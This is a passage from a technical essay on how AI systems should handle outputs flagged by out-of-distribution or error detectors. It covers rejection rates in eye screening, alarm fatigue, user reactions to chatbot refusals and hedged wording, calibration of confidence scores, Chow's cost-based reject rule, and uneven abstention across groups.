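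Specialists can read many pictures that an AI system rejects. In one study covered by the review *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*, an AI system rejected 36 per cent of pictures and an ophthalmologist rejected 16 per cent. If both looked at the same pictures, the ophthalmologist could read at least 20 of every 36 that the system rejected. Rejection rates vary between clinics and systems. The review gives a range of 3 to 24 per cent for several other studies, and the trade magazine Retinal Physician gives 8 to 39 per cent for Thailand. A clinic therefore needs to measure the rate with its own camera and lighting before it plans staff time for rejected cases.

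*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The system detected 91.4 per cent of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8 per cent for specialists who read the same patients' pictures. Even so, 31.5 per cent of patients received a referral, whether for signs of disease, unreadable pictures or poor eyesight. Google has since reported that the model has supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide.

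A rejection message could save the nurses some time by giving the cause, such as a dark area or blur, and indicating whether another photograph is likely to help. A clouded lens in the patient's eye, for instance, will also spoil a second photograph, so a nurse who knew this was the cause could send the first one straight to a specialist.

### Warnings that are usually wrong

Even a clear message doesn't help if people have stopped reading it. When improper inputs are rare, most of a detector's flags may be false alarms, even if its false-alarm rate is low. Much of the evidence on how a high share of false alarms affects people comes from intensive care, where monitors sound an alarm when a measurement such as blood pressure leaves its normal range.

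*Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites estimates that 80 to 99 per cent of hospital alarms are false or clinically unimportant. Staff become less sensitive to alarms, respond slowly or switch them off, a problem known as alarm fatigue. In one survey cited by the review *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93 per cent of nurses reported that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. The review also found that time spent on false alarms reduces nurses' trust in the equipment.

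*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports a similar result from observing nurses at work. A response counted as effective if the nurse checked the alarm, interpreted the patient's signs and then dealt with the cause or told a doctor. Nurses responded effectively to 38.9 per cent of alarms before they received a training manual and to 46.9 per cent afterwards. Even with the manual, they silenced, switched off, ignored or delayed responding to more than half of the alarms without dealing with them properly.

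Some of these responses are reasonable for the particular alarm. In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, a nurse describes silencing an alarm that has sounded continuously for a patient who has been in the unit for several days. But the habit of silencing alarms, or a monitor left silenced, can lead staff to miss a real emergency. Another nurse recalls a patient whose blood pressure suddenly fell while a colleague was facing away. Someone had silenced the blood pressure alarm, so nobody noticed in time. The patient survived but didn't recover well.

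These studies don't measure how users respond to flags from a neural network, and a hospital monitor is much louder and harder to avoid than a line of text in a report. Surveys and interviews also can't establish how much of the poor response is due to false alarms rather than heavy workloads. Still, the same thing could easily happen with a detector, because a radiologist who has dismissed 50 false warnings has little reason to study the next one.

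The hospital evidence supports interrupting people only for flags that need a decision from them. A system can record a borderline flag without showing it. Silencing one source of flags should leave the others on, as with memory errors in Linux, because the nurse's colleague needed the blood pressure alarm even if other alarms were a nuisance. Training people seems to be a weak substitute for lowering the false-alarm rate.

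### Refusals from a chatbot

A chatbot's refusal doesn't interrupt anyone, but it disappoints a person who wanted an answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 599 people in the United States to each rate 18 responses to general questions about subjects such as health, law and finance. The responses included true answers, false answers and refusals. The researchers used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write true and false answers to the same questions, so that differences between the questions wouldn't affect the comparison.

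One group received no refusals. Other groups received two or four refusals among their 18 responses. Some refusals included no reason, while others came with the explanation that the system had found too little or conflicting information.

People preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Explaining a refusal helped only when refusals were rare. With two refusals in 18, an explanation raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. With four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance.

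Users rated the best refusing system slightly lower than the one that never refused, even though half of the latter's answers were false. Average satisfaction over all 18 responses was 3.21 for the group with two explained refusals and 3.38 for the group with none. The difference only just reached statistical significance, but it suggests a problem for companies that train or choose models by user ratings, because the ratings could reward guessing.

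People also rated the accuracy of the answers a system did give about the same whether it sometimes refused or never did. Developers therefore can't count on occasional refusals to show users how careful the system is.

People who strongly prefer definite answers to uncertainty judged the refusing systems more harshly overall and were worse at distinguishing true answers from false ones. On the five-point accuracy scale, they rated true answers 0.72 points higher than false ones, compared with 0.93 points for people with a weak preference. The users who most dislike refusals may therefore be among those most likely to accept a wrong answer instead.

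The experiment measured participants' opinions, not their decisions. They didn't need the answers and lost nothing by accepting a false one. All the questions had known answers, so each refusal was in effect a false alarm, and people might be more tolerant of refusals when a question can't be answered. For a chatbot, the results support short explanations and few unnecessary refusals, but not replacing refusals with guesses, because satisfaction with a false answer doesn't measure the harm it might do.

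### How users read "I'm not sure"

A chatbot can also tag its output in ordinary language by expressing doubt in the same sentence as the answer. The wording strongly affects whether people use the answer. Nahar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's confidence in a language model and their reliance on it.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compares many such phrases. The table shows how often people relied on an answer that began with each one.

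| Start of the answer | People who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's" | 8% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements for each phrase. The difference between "not completely sure" and "not entirely sure" would then be only two people, and between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" four. The gap between the phrases that express doubt and those that express confidence is far too large to be due to chance.

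People treated "not sure" almost as a refusal. This is useful if the answer is probably wrong, but a chatbot that adds the phrase to every answer would lead people to ignore many correct ones. The wording should therefore depend on the detector's score. Developers could choose two or three fixed phrases, test how their own users respond to each, and reserve "I'm not sure" for answers they don't mind people ignoring. Letting the model choose its own wording is riskier, because writing "I'm sure" instead of "I'm pretty sure" could make people rely much more on an answer that is no more reliable.

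### Learning what a confidence score means

Numbers can express smaller differences than words, but the numbers are often wrong. An overconfident model may report 90 per cent confidence in answers that are right only 70 per cent of the time. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for this.

In one experiment, 200 people watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI system's judgement of which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that judgement. They had to decide whether the system was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful information. After each of 50 trials, people immediately learned whether they had decided correctly, and they earned a cent for each correct decision.

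The system was right half the time in every group, but its confidence scores differed. They were well centred for one group, too high for another and too low for a third. For the fourth, they were reversed, so low confidence meant the system was probably right. The table shows how often people decided correctly. Someone who knew the pattern perfectly could have done so 97 per cent of the time.

| Confidence scores | First 10 trials | Last 10 trials |
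|---|---|---|
| Well centred | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct almost perfectly for scores that were too high or too low, and by the end they did as well with these as with well-centred scores. Reversed scores were much harder. Of the people given reversed scores, 44 per cent failed to reach 60 per cent accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15 per cent in the other groups.

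Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model. If c is the confidence that the system reports and v is the person's estimate of the chance that it is right, then

log( v / (1 − v) ) = b + w · log( c / (1 − c) )

Here b is the person's general trust in the system, and w is how strongly the person responds to its confidence. A negative w means that the person has learned to trust low scores more than high ones. After each trial, the person compares the estimate with the outcome g, which is 1 if the system was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts both numbers:

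b ← b + α · (g − v)

w ← w + β · (g − v) · log( c / (1 − c) )

The learning rates α and β control the size of each adjustment. For example, if a person thinks the system has an 80 per cent chance of being right and it is wrong, the error g − v is −0.8. For people whose system was overconfident, Li and Steyvers estimated α at 0.46 after a wrong answer, so in this example b falls by about 0.37. They estimated α at 0.29 after a right answer, so these people lost trust faster than they gained it.

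A person starts to believe the system when v equals one half, which happens when the log term on the right equals −b/w. The average values in the overconfident group put this point at a reported confidence of roughly 25 per cent at the start and about 66 per cent at the end. The best point was 75 per cent, so people had corrected most of the error but still trusted the system a little too readily.

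The failure with reversed scores may matter most to designers. A detector's anomaly score rises as the output becomes less reliable, so a tag such as "anomaly score 595" works in the opposite way to a confidence score. The label makes it less misleading than a reversed score called "confidence", but users who see anomaly and confidence scores on one screen could easily confuse them. It would be safer to convert the anomaly score to a scale on which higher always means more reliable. The scale should also stay the same when developers update the model or the detector, so that users don't have to relearn it.

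The experiment made learning unusually easy because people received immediate feedback on every trial, and the confidence scores for right and wrong answers hardly overlapped. A clinician may wait weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was right, or never find out. Jabbour and colleagues cite Li and Steyvers for a possible explanation of why clinicians who had used decision-support tools before missed fewer treatments after a deferral. But most of those clinicians reported using such tools only sometimes or rarely, so they may have had little chance to learn this way.

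A service can create some of this feedback itself by showing users how earlier flagged cases turned out, including those where the model would have been right. For example, a radiology department could review 20 old deferrals with new staff, give the confirmed diagnosis after each one, and then check whether the staff still treat a deferral as a sign that the patient is healthy.

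## Choosing a response from error rates and costs

The best response to a flag depends on how likely the output is to be wrong and how serious each possible mistake would be, neither of which can be determined from the false-alarm rate alone.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of improper inputs and raises false alarms on 5 per cent of proper ones. If 1 input in 1,000 is improper, then out of 100,000 inputs the detector correctly flags 95 of the 100 improper ones and wrongly flags 4,995 of the 99,900 proper ones, so only about 2 per cent of its flags are correct. If 1 input in 10 is improper, the same detector raises 9,500 correct flags and 4,500 false ones, so about 68 per cent are correct.

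With f for the share of inputs that are improper, d for the detection rate and e for the false-alarm rate, as in the section on suspending the computation, the share of flags that are right is

f·d / ( f·d + (1 − f)·e )

A flag multiplies the odds that an input is improper by d/e, which is 19 here. If the odds start at 1 to 999, one flag raises them to 19 to 999. If a second detector with the same rates also flagged the input, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, the odds would rise to 361 to 999, a probability of about 27 per cent. With one detector, half of the flags would be right if the false-alarm rate fell to about 0.1 per cent.

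A detection rate of 95 per cent is also optimistic. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 image classifiers with detectors that use the classifier's output scores. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, these detectors missed more than 60 per cent of OOD images on average. With a detection rate of 40 per cent and the same false-alarm rate, fewer than half of the flags would be correct even if 1 input in 10 were improper.

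The share of improper inputs, f, can also change suddenly. When a camera breaks, nearly every frame becomes improper, so a long run of flags is much stronger evidence than a single flag. An application that knows its detector's error rates can estimate f from the share of recent inputs that were flagged. If that share is 14 per cent, f is (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05), or 10 per cent. The least reliable number in this calculation is the detection rate, d, because the application can measure it only on improper inputs it has already seen.

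### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A detector should indicate to the application whether the output is wrong, but many detectors measure how much the input differs from the training data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that engineers should judge a detector by the errors it catches. They call the inputs that a network answers correctly its scope, and they use "out-of-model-scope detection" for finding all other inputs.

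They argue that nobody can say exactly where OOD begins. Their network classified 93.7 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly. As they brightened the pictures in three steps, its accuracy fell to 80.4, 55.2 and 37.9 per cent. If pictures at the first step count as OOD, a perfect OOD detector will reject all of them, including the four in five or so that the network classifies correctly. If they count as familiar, the detector will accept them all, and about one answer in five will be wrong.

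The other argument is that networks make mistakes on familiar inputs too. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the known labels to reject every OOD picture and accept every familiar one. They tested it on 54 combinations of network and OOD pictures, covering new classes, altered pictures and deliberate attacks. Even with new classes, where every answer the network gives is wrong, the perfect detector missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors in most cases. It missed more with altered pictures and attacks.

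These tests contained many OOD pictures, and the share of missed errors would be far higher where OOD pictures are rare. For example, a network might be right on 93.7 per cent of familiar pictures and wrong on every picture of a new class. If half of the pictures show new classes, a perfect OOD detector misses 6 per cent of the errors. If only 1 per cent do, it misses 86 per cent, because nearly all the errors are then on familiar pictures, which it does not flag.

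Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors and found that their ranking changed when they were scored on catching the network's errors instead of OOD pictures. A developer who chooses a detector by its published OOD score may therefore pick the wrong one. For detectors that learn what normal inputs look like, Guérin and colleagues suggest an easy improvement: leaving out the training pictures that the network gets wrong. For one detector, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75 to 77 per cent, with almost no loss of precision.

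Dario and colleagues provide a more realistic test with their runway-finding network, which made an error on 20.2 per cent of 2,212 ordinary test images. The table, calculated from their results, shows how three monitors performed on those images.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught | Rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft's position and angle | 20.5% | 23% | 22% |
| Unusual brightness, colour or detail (OOD) | 19.1% | 20% | 21% |
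| Unusual activations in the network | 10.6% | 20% | 38% |
| All three together | 40.8% | 48% | 24% |

On this set, the OOD monitor was barely better than chance, because about 20 per cent of images rejected at random would also have had incorrect outputs. It was far more useful on damaged images. With the heaviest random noise, it rejected every image, and 82 per cent of them had incorrect outputs, while the activation monitor caught only 6 per cent of the errors. An application that must handle both ordinary mistakes and failing cameras therefore needs both kinds of monitor.

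### Abstaining for two reasons

Several research groups have built systems that abstain both on OOD inputs and on familiar inputs that the model is likely to get wrong. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, did this for a classifier that labels two-second recordings of brain activity as normal or abnormal. One detector, SITN, uses a separate model of the training recordings. The other converts the classifier's top confidence score into an estimated chance of being right and rejects any recording below 60 per cent.

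They made OOD recordings by changing the sampling rate from 100 measurements a second, which the classifier expects, to 200. This mismatch can easily happen in practice. The mixed set in the table contains the original and altered versions of each recording.

| Rejection method | Originals answered | Accuracy | Mixed set answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 67.5% |
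| SITN | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Confidence | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| Both | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

The confidence score identified difficult recordings but few of the altered ones, on which the classifier was only about 55 per cent accurate. SITN rejected more than 99 per cent of the altered recordings but had almost no effect on ordinary errors. Together they kept accuracy at 84.1 per cent on both sets. SITN did less well on subtler faults. When two of the 19 electrodes were swapped, it scored 75 on a scale where 50 is chance.

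Using two scores helps less when the OOD inputs resemble proper ones. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) rates systems by F1, which is higher when a system answers more familiar inputs correctly and accepts fewer inputs that are OOD or that it misclassifies. On small pictures in 100 classes, adding the best OOD score to the confidence score raised F1 from 57.0 to 59.2 when the OOD pictures were very different, but only from 67.4 to 67.7 when they were similar.

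Those figures use the best thresholds for each test, which a developer can't know in advance. In a more realistic trial, Li, Sha and colleagues set both thresholds using one collection of OOD pictures and then tested them on another. F1 was 26.0, compared with 31.9 for the best possible thresholds. Using both thresholds was still better than using either one alone, which gave 24.4 and 24.9. The ideal confidence threshold changed from 0.93 to 0.37 between the two collections.

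A good OOD detector can be a poor guide to when to abstain. *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025) studied a classifier that identifies which part of a fetus an ultrasound image shows. It found that models trained to recognise the type of scanner detected changes in image characteristics better than models trained on the classifier's own task, but were worse at deciding when the classifier should abstain. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) trains a monitor to predict whether an object detector has missed a person, the error that matters most for safety, rather than whether the input is OOD.

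### Chow's rule

Once a system has an estimate of how likely its output is to be wrong, it can compare the expected costs of answering and abstaining. Let p be the probability that the output is wrong, w the cost of a wrong answer that somebody uses, and s the cost of giving no answer. Answering costs pw on average, and abstaining costs s whatever the right answer is. Abstaining is therefore cheaper when pw > s, or

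p > s / w

C. K. Chow published this rule in 1970. If a wrong answer costs 100 and abstaining costs 20, the system should abstain when the chance of error is above 20 per cent. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule in its usual form, in which an error costs 1, abstaining costs c, and the system abstains when its most likely answer has a probability of at most 1 − c.

The system's probability estimate has to be accurate only near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if c is 0.2, it makes no difference whether an answer has a probability of 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above the threshold of 0.8.

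Abstaining is also worthwhile only if it costs less than guessing. With two equally likely answers, a guess is wrong half the time, so a system should never abstain if s is more than half of w. Bomatter and Gouk's 60 per cent threshold corresponds to an s of 0.4w, which is close to that limit. A hospital that considered a wrong reading five times as costly as a referral would require 80 per cent confidence and abstain more often. Bomatter and Gouk say the threshold should depend on these costs.

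The simple rule assumes that all errors cost the same. Suppose instead that missing a disease costs 100, a false diagnosis costs 10 and a referral costs 5. If x is the probability of disease, answering "healthy" costs 100x on average and answering "disease" costs 10(1 − x). The system should answer "healthy" when x is below 5 per cent, "disease" when it is above 50 per cent, and refer everyone in between.

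### Adding a tag

Tagging is a third option, and its value depends on what people do with the tag. Let h be the share of wrong answers that a tag leads people to catch, and t the cost of making them doubt a good answer, for example the time they spend checking it. The expected costs are

- delivering the output plainly: pw
- tagging it: pw(1 − h) + (1 − p)t
- withholding it: s

Suppose w = 100, h = 0.5, t = 4 and s = 20.

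| Chance that the output is wrong | Deliver plainly | Tag | Withhold | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0 | 4.9 | 20 | Deliver plainly |
| 20% | 20.0 | 13.2 | 20 | Tag |
| 50% | 50.0 | 27.0 | 20 | Withhold |

Setting the first two costs equal gives the point where tagging becomes cheaper than plain delivery, and setting the last two equal gives the point where withholding becomes cheaper than tagging:

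p₁ = t / (t + hw) = 4 / 54 ≈ 7%

p₂ = (s − t) / (w(1 − h) − t) = 16 / 46 ≈ 35%

The system should therefore deliver the output untagged when p is below about 7 per cent, tag it between 7 and 35 per cent, and withhold it above that. At 20 per cent, where answering and abstaining have the same expected loss under Chow's rule, tagging reduces that loss by a third.

This calculation assigns no cost to a wrong answer that someone catches, but that person still has no answer, which costs s. Including this cost narrows the tagging band to between 9 and 29 per cent.

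Any of the three responses to a flag can be right, depending on how common improper inputs are. For the detector from the start of this section, suppose the network is wrong on every improper input and on 5 per cent of proper ones.

| Improper inputs | Flags that are right | Chance that a flagged output is wrong | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 7% | Deliver plainly (just) |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 20% | Tag |
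| 1 in 10 | 68% | 69% | Withhold |

The first row is very close to the boundary. Proper inputs that raise false alarms are often difficult for the network, as Krumpl and colleagues found with confidence scores. If the network is wrong on 10 per cent of the proper inputs that raise flags, the chance of error rises to 12 per cent and tagging becomes the better choice.

### How the bands move

The next table changes one or two of the values and keeps the rest.

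| Situation | Deliver plainly | Tag | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | Below 7% | 7–35% | Above 35% |
| People catch fewer errors (h = 0.25) | Below 14% | 14–23% | Above 23% |
| People ignore tags (h = 0) | Below 20% | Never | Above 20% |
| The user can easily retake the photo (s = 5) | Below 5% | Never | Above 5% |
| Stopping is dangerous (s = 60) | Below 7% | Above 7% | Never |
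| Stopping is dangerous and nobody reads tags (s = 60, h = 0) | Below 60% | Never | Above 60% |

With the original costs, tagging is worthwhile only if it leads people to catch more than 16 per cent of wrong answers. Below that, the tagging band disappears and Chow's rule applies. If withholding an output costs 50 or more, the system should never do it, because a tagged output costs at most 50 even when it is certain to be wrong.

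The values also affect each other. If a designer lowers p₁ to tag more outputs, a larger share of the tags will be on good answers, and people may start to ignore them, as hospital staff do with alarms. That lowers h and raises the best value of p₁. A designer should therefore measure h at the rate of tagging users will see. A strongly worded tag can instead make people reject good answers as well as bad ones. Then t approaches s, and the tag works almost like withholding the output. Software that discards every tagged result, as in Tesla's design, has the same effect.

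For a vehicle or robot, s is the expected cost of the fallback, including any danger that stopping creates. It can change from second to second, since braking is much more dangerous in front of a lorry than on an empty road. For a cloud service, suspending the computation lowers s by saving some processing, but this saving is usually small compared with the cost of leaving a user without an answer.

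### When the probability is unreliable

The rule is only as reliable as the estimate of p, and p is hardest to estimate for unfamiliar inputs. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which never happens in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate threshold for each class to offset some of the error. Separate thresholds help if the estimates for a class are consistently too high or too low, but an input that belongs to no class needs a different remedy.

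A classifier's confidence depends mainly on how far an input lies from the boundary between its classes. A picture of an airplane may lie far on the dog side of a cat-and-dog classifier's boundary, and so be confidently labeled a dog. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) found that methods designed to abstain on ambiguous inputs correctly rejected shifted inputs near the boundary but accepted those far from it.

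A separate model of the training data avoids this problem, and it worked well for Bomatter and Gouk. But Li, Lu and colleagues argue that such models are not a general solution, because an input can be likely under the model and still come from a different source. One image-generating model they tested failed badly at detecting OOD pictures. The results may differ partly because Bomatter and Gouk altered the signals of familiar recordings, while many image tests use new kinds of object.

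Small errors in p near a boundary do little harm, because the two responses cost almost the same there. In the example, tagging an output with a 6 per cent chance of error costs 6.8, and delivering it untagged costs 6. Large errors do much more harm. If the system estimates p at 2 per cent when it is really 90 per cent, it delivers the output untagged at an expected cost of 90, whereas withholding it would have cost 20.

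Developers can estimate p by checking a sample of past outputs in each range of detector scores. If 12 of 200 outputs in one range were wrong, the estimate is 6 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3.5 to 10 per cent, so p could be above or below the 7 per cent boundary. For scores higher than any in the sample, the developer has no estimate. A cautious system should treat p as high there and withhold the output or use a fallback, unless doing so is itself dangerous.

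### Whose costs count

The formula adds up costs that may fall on different people. In the Thai eye clinics, for example, rejecting a poor picture meant that the patient had to travel to another clinic. Suppose w is 100 for everyone, but a withheld answer costs the clinic 5 and the patient 30. Under Chow's rule, the clinic would withhold any result with more than a 5 per cent chance of error, while the patient would want any result with up to a 30 per cent chance of error. A designer who asks only the clinic will set the threshold too low for the patients.

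Errors can also harm people who never use the system, such as a pedestrian near a driverless car. Designers have to count those harms deliberately, since no customer will report them. Putting numbers on them is difficult, but any threshold already implies a ratio between s and w, and writing that ratio down lets others challenge it.

When people can't agree on costs, it may be more practical to limit the number of withheld answers. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes methods that minimise errors while keeping the share of rejected inputs below a set limit. If specialists can review 50 of a clinic's 1,000 daily pictures, the system can send them the 50 with the highest estimated chance of error. This uses the specialists' full capacity, but on some days more than 50 pictures may need review.

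### Uneven effects across groups

Abstaining can raise a system's average accuracy but make it less fair. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that it can widen the accuracy gap between groups of people, and warned that developers may overlook this if they check only the average. According to the survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), this happens when a model relies on spurious correlations, patterns that accompany the right answer in the training data but are not a reason for it.

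For example, if most of the sick patients in the training data came from one hospital, the network may learn to recognise that hospital's scanner. It could then classify sick patients from other hospitals as healthy with high confidence, so a confidence threshold wouldn't catch those errors. The table shows how this could affect 900 patients in group A and 100 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
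|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers before abstaining | 90 of 900 | 30 of 100 | 120 of 1,000 |
| Answers withheld | 100, of which 60 wrong | 10, of which 2 wrong | 110, of which 62 wrong |
| Accuracy before | 90% | 70% | 88% |
| Accuracy of the remaining answers | 96% | 69% | 93% |

Overall accuracy rises by five points, but the gap between the groups grows from 20 points to 27. The threshold gives Group B almost no protection because the network's mistakes about that group have high confidence scores.

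The 2020 study found that abstention could still work well on models that were equally accurate for every group before they abstained. Accuracy without abstention also strongly indicates how large the gap will become, so developers can check for the problem before they set a threshold. The survey describes one remedy called group distributionally robust optimisation, which concentrates training on the group with the worst results. To use it, developers need to know which groups matter and, usually, who belongs to them.

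Groups can also differ in how often they get an answer. An OOD detector may flag more people from a group with few examples in the training data. If a clinic withholds 5 per cent of results from one group and 30 per cent from another, the second group faces six times the rate of referrals and delays, even if the delivered results are equally accurate. The 2020 study left the fairness of such differences for future work. Forcing equal rates of abstention could make matters worse, because the system would either deliver doubtful answers to the second group or withhold good ones from the first. Collecting more training data from the second group addresses the cause. Until then, developers should report the share of answers withheld and the accuracy of the rest separately for each group.

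### Who should set the thresholds

The calculation needs information from both the model's supplier and the application's developer. The supplier knows how the detector works and can test it on many kinds of input. The developer knows how much harm a wrong or missing answer does, can find out how users respond to tags, and can estimate how common improper inputs are. In *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) point out that quality criteria depend heavily on the application. For example, software for analysing job applications needs a different assessment from software for inspecting car bodies. Sinha and colleagues similarly suggest measuring a robot's model by its effect on the task, such as how well a drone lands.

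In most cases the developer should therefore set the thresholds, as Amazon's patent allows. The supplier should provide a score for each output as well as a yes-or-no flag. It should also provide a table of miss and false-alarm rates at different thresholds for several kinds of improper input. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) describes plotting accuracy against the share of rejected inputs as the cost of rejection varies. A developer can use this curve to quickly find a new threshold when costs change.

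The developer needs to check the thresholds on the application's own inputs, since Li, Sha and colleagues found that thresholds chosen on one mixture of inputs worked poorly on another. The supplier should announce any update that changes the scores, because a threshold of 200 may flag different inputs afterwards. Many developers will never set a threshold, so the supplier must also choose a default. For a photo album, a reasonable default is to deliver every output with its score, but a medical product should require the hospital to make a choice before it can use the system.

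A developer who bears the losses from withheld answers but not from injuries to others has a reason to set the threshold too high. For driverless cars, drones and safety filters on language models, the developer should therefore need the supplier's or a regulator's agreement to make the system less cautious, but not to make it more cautious.
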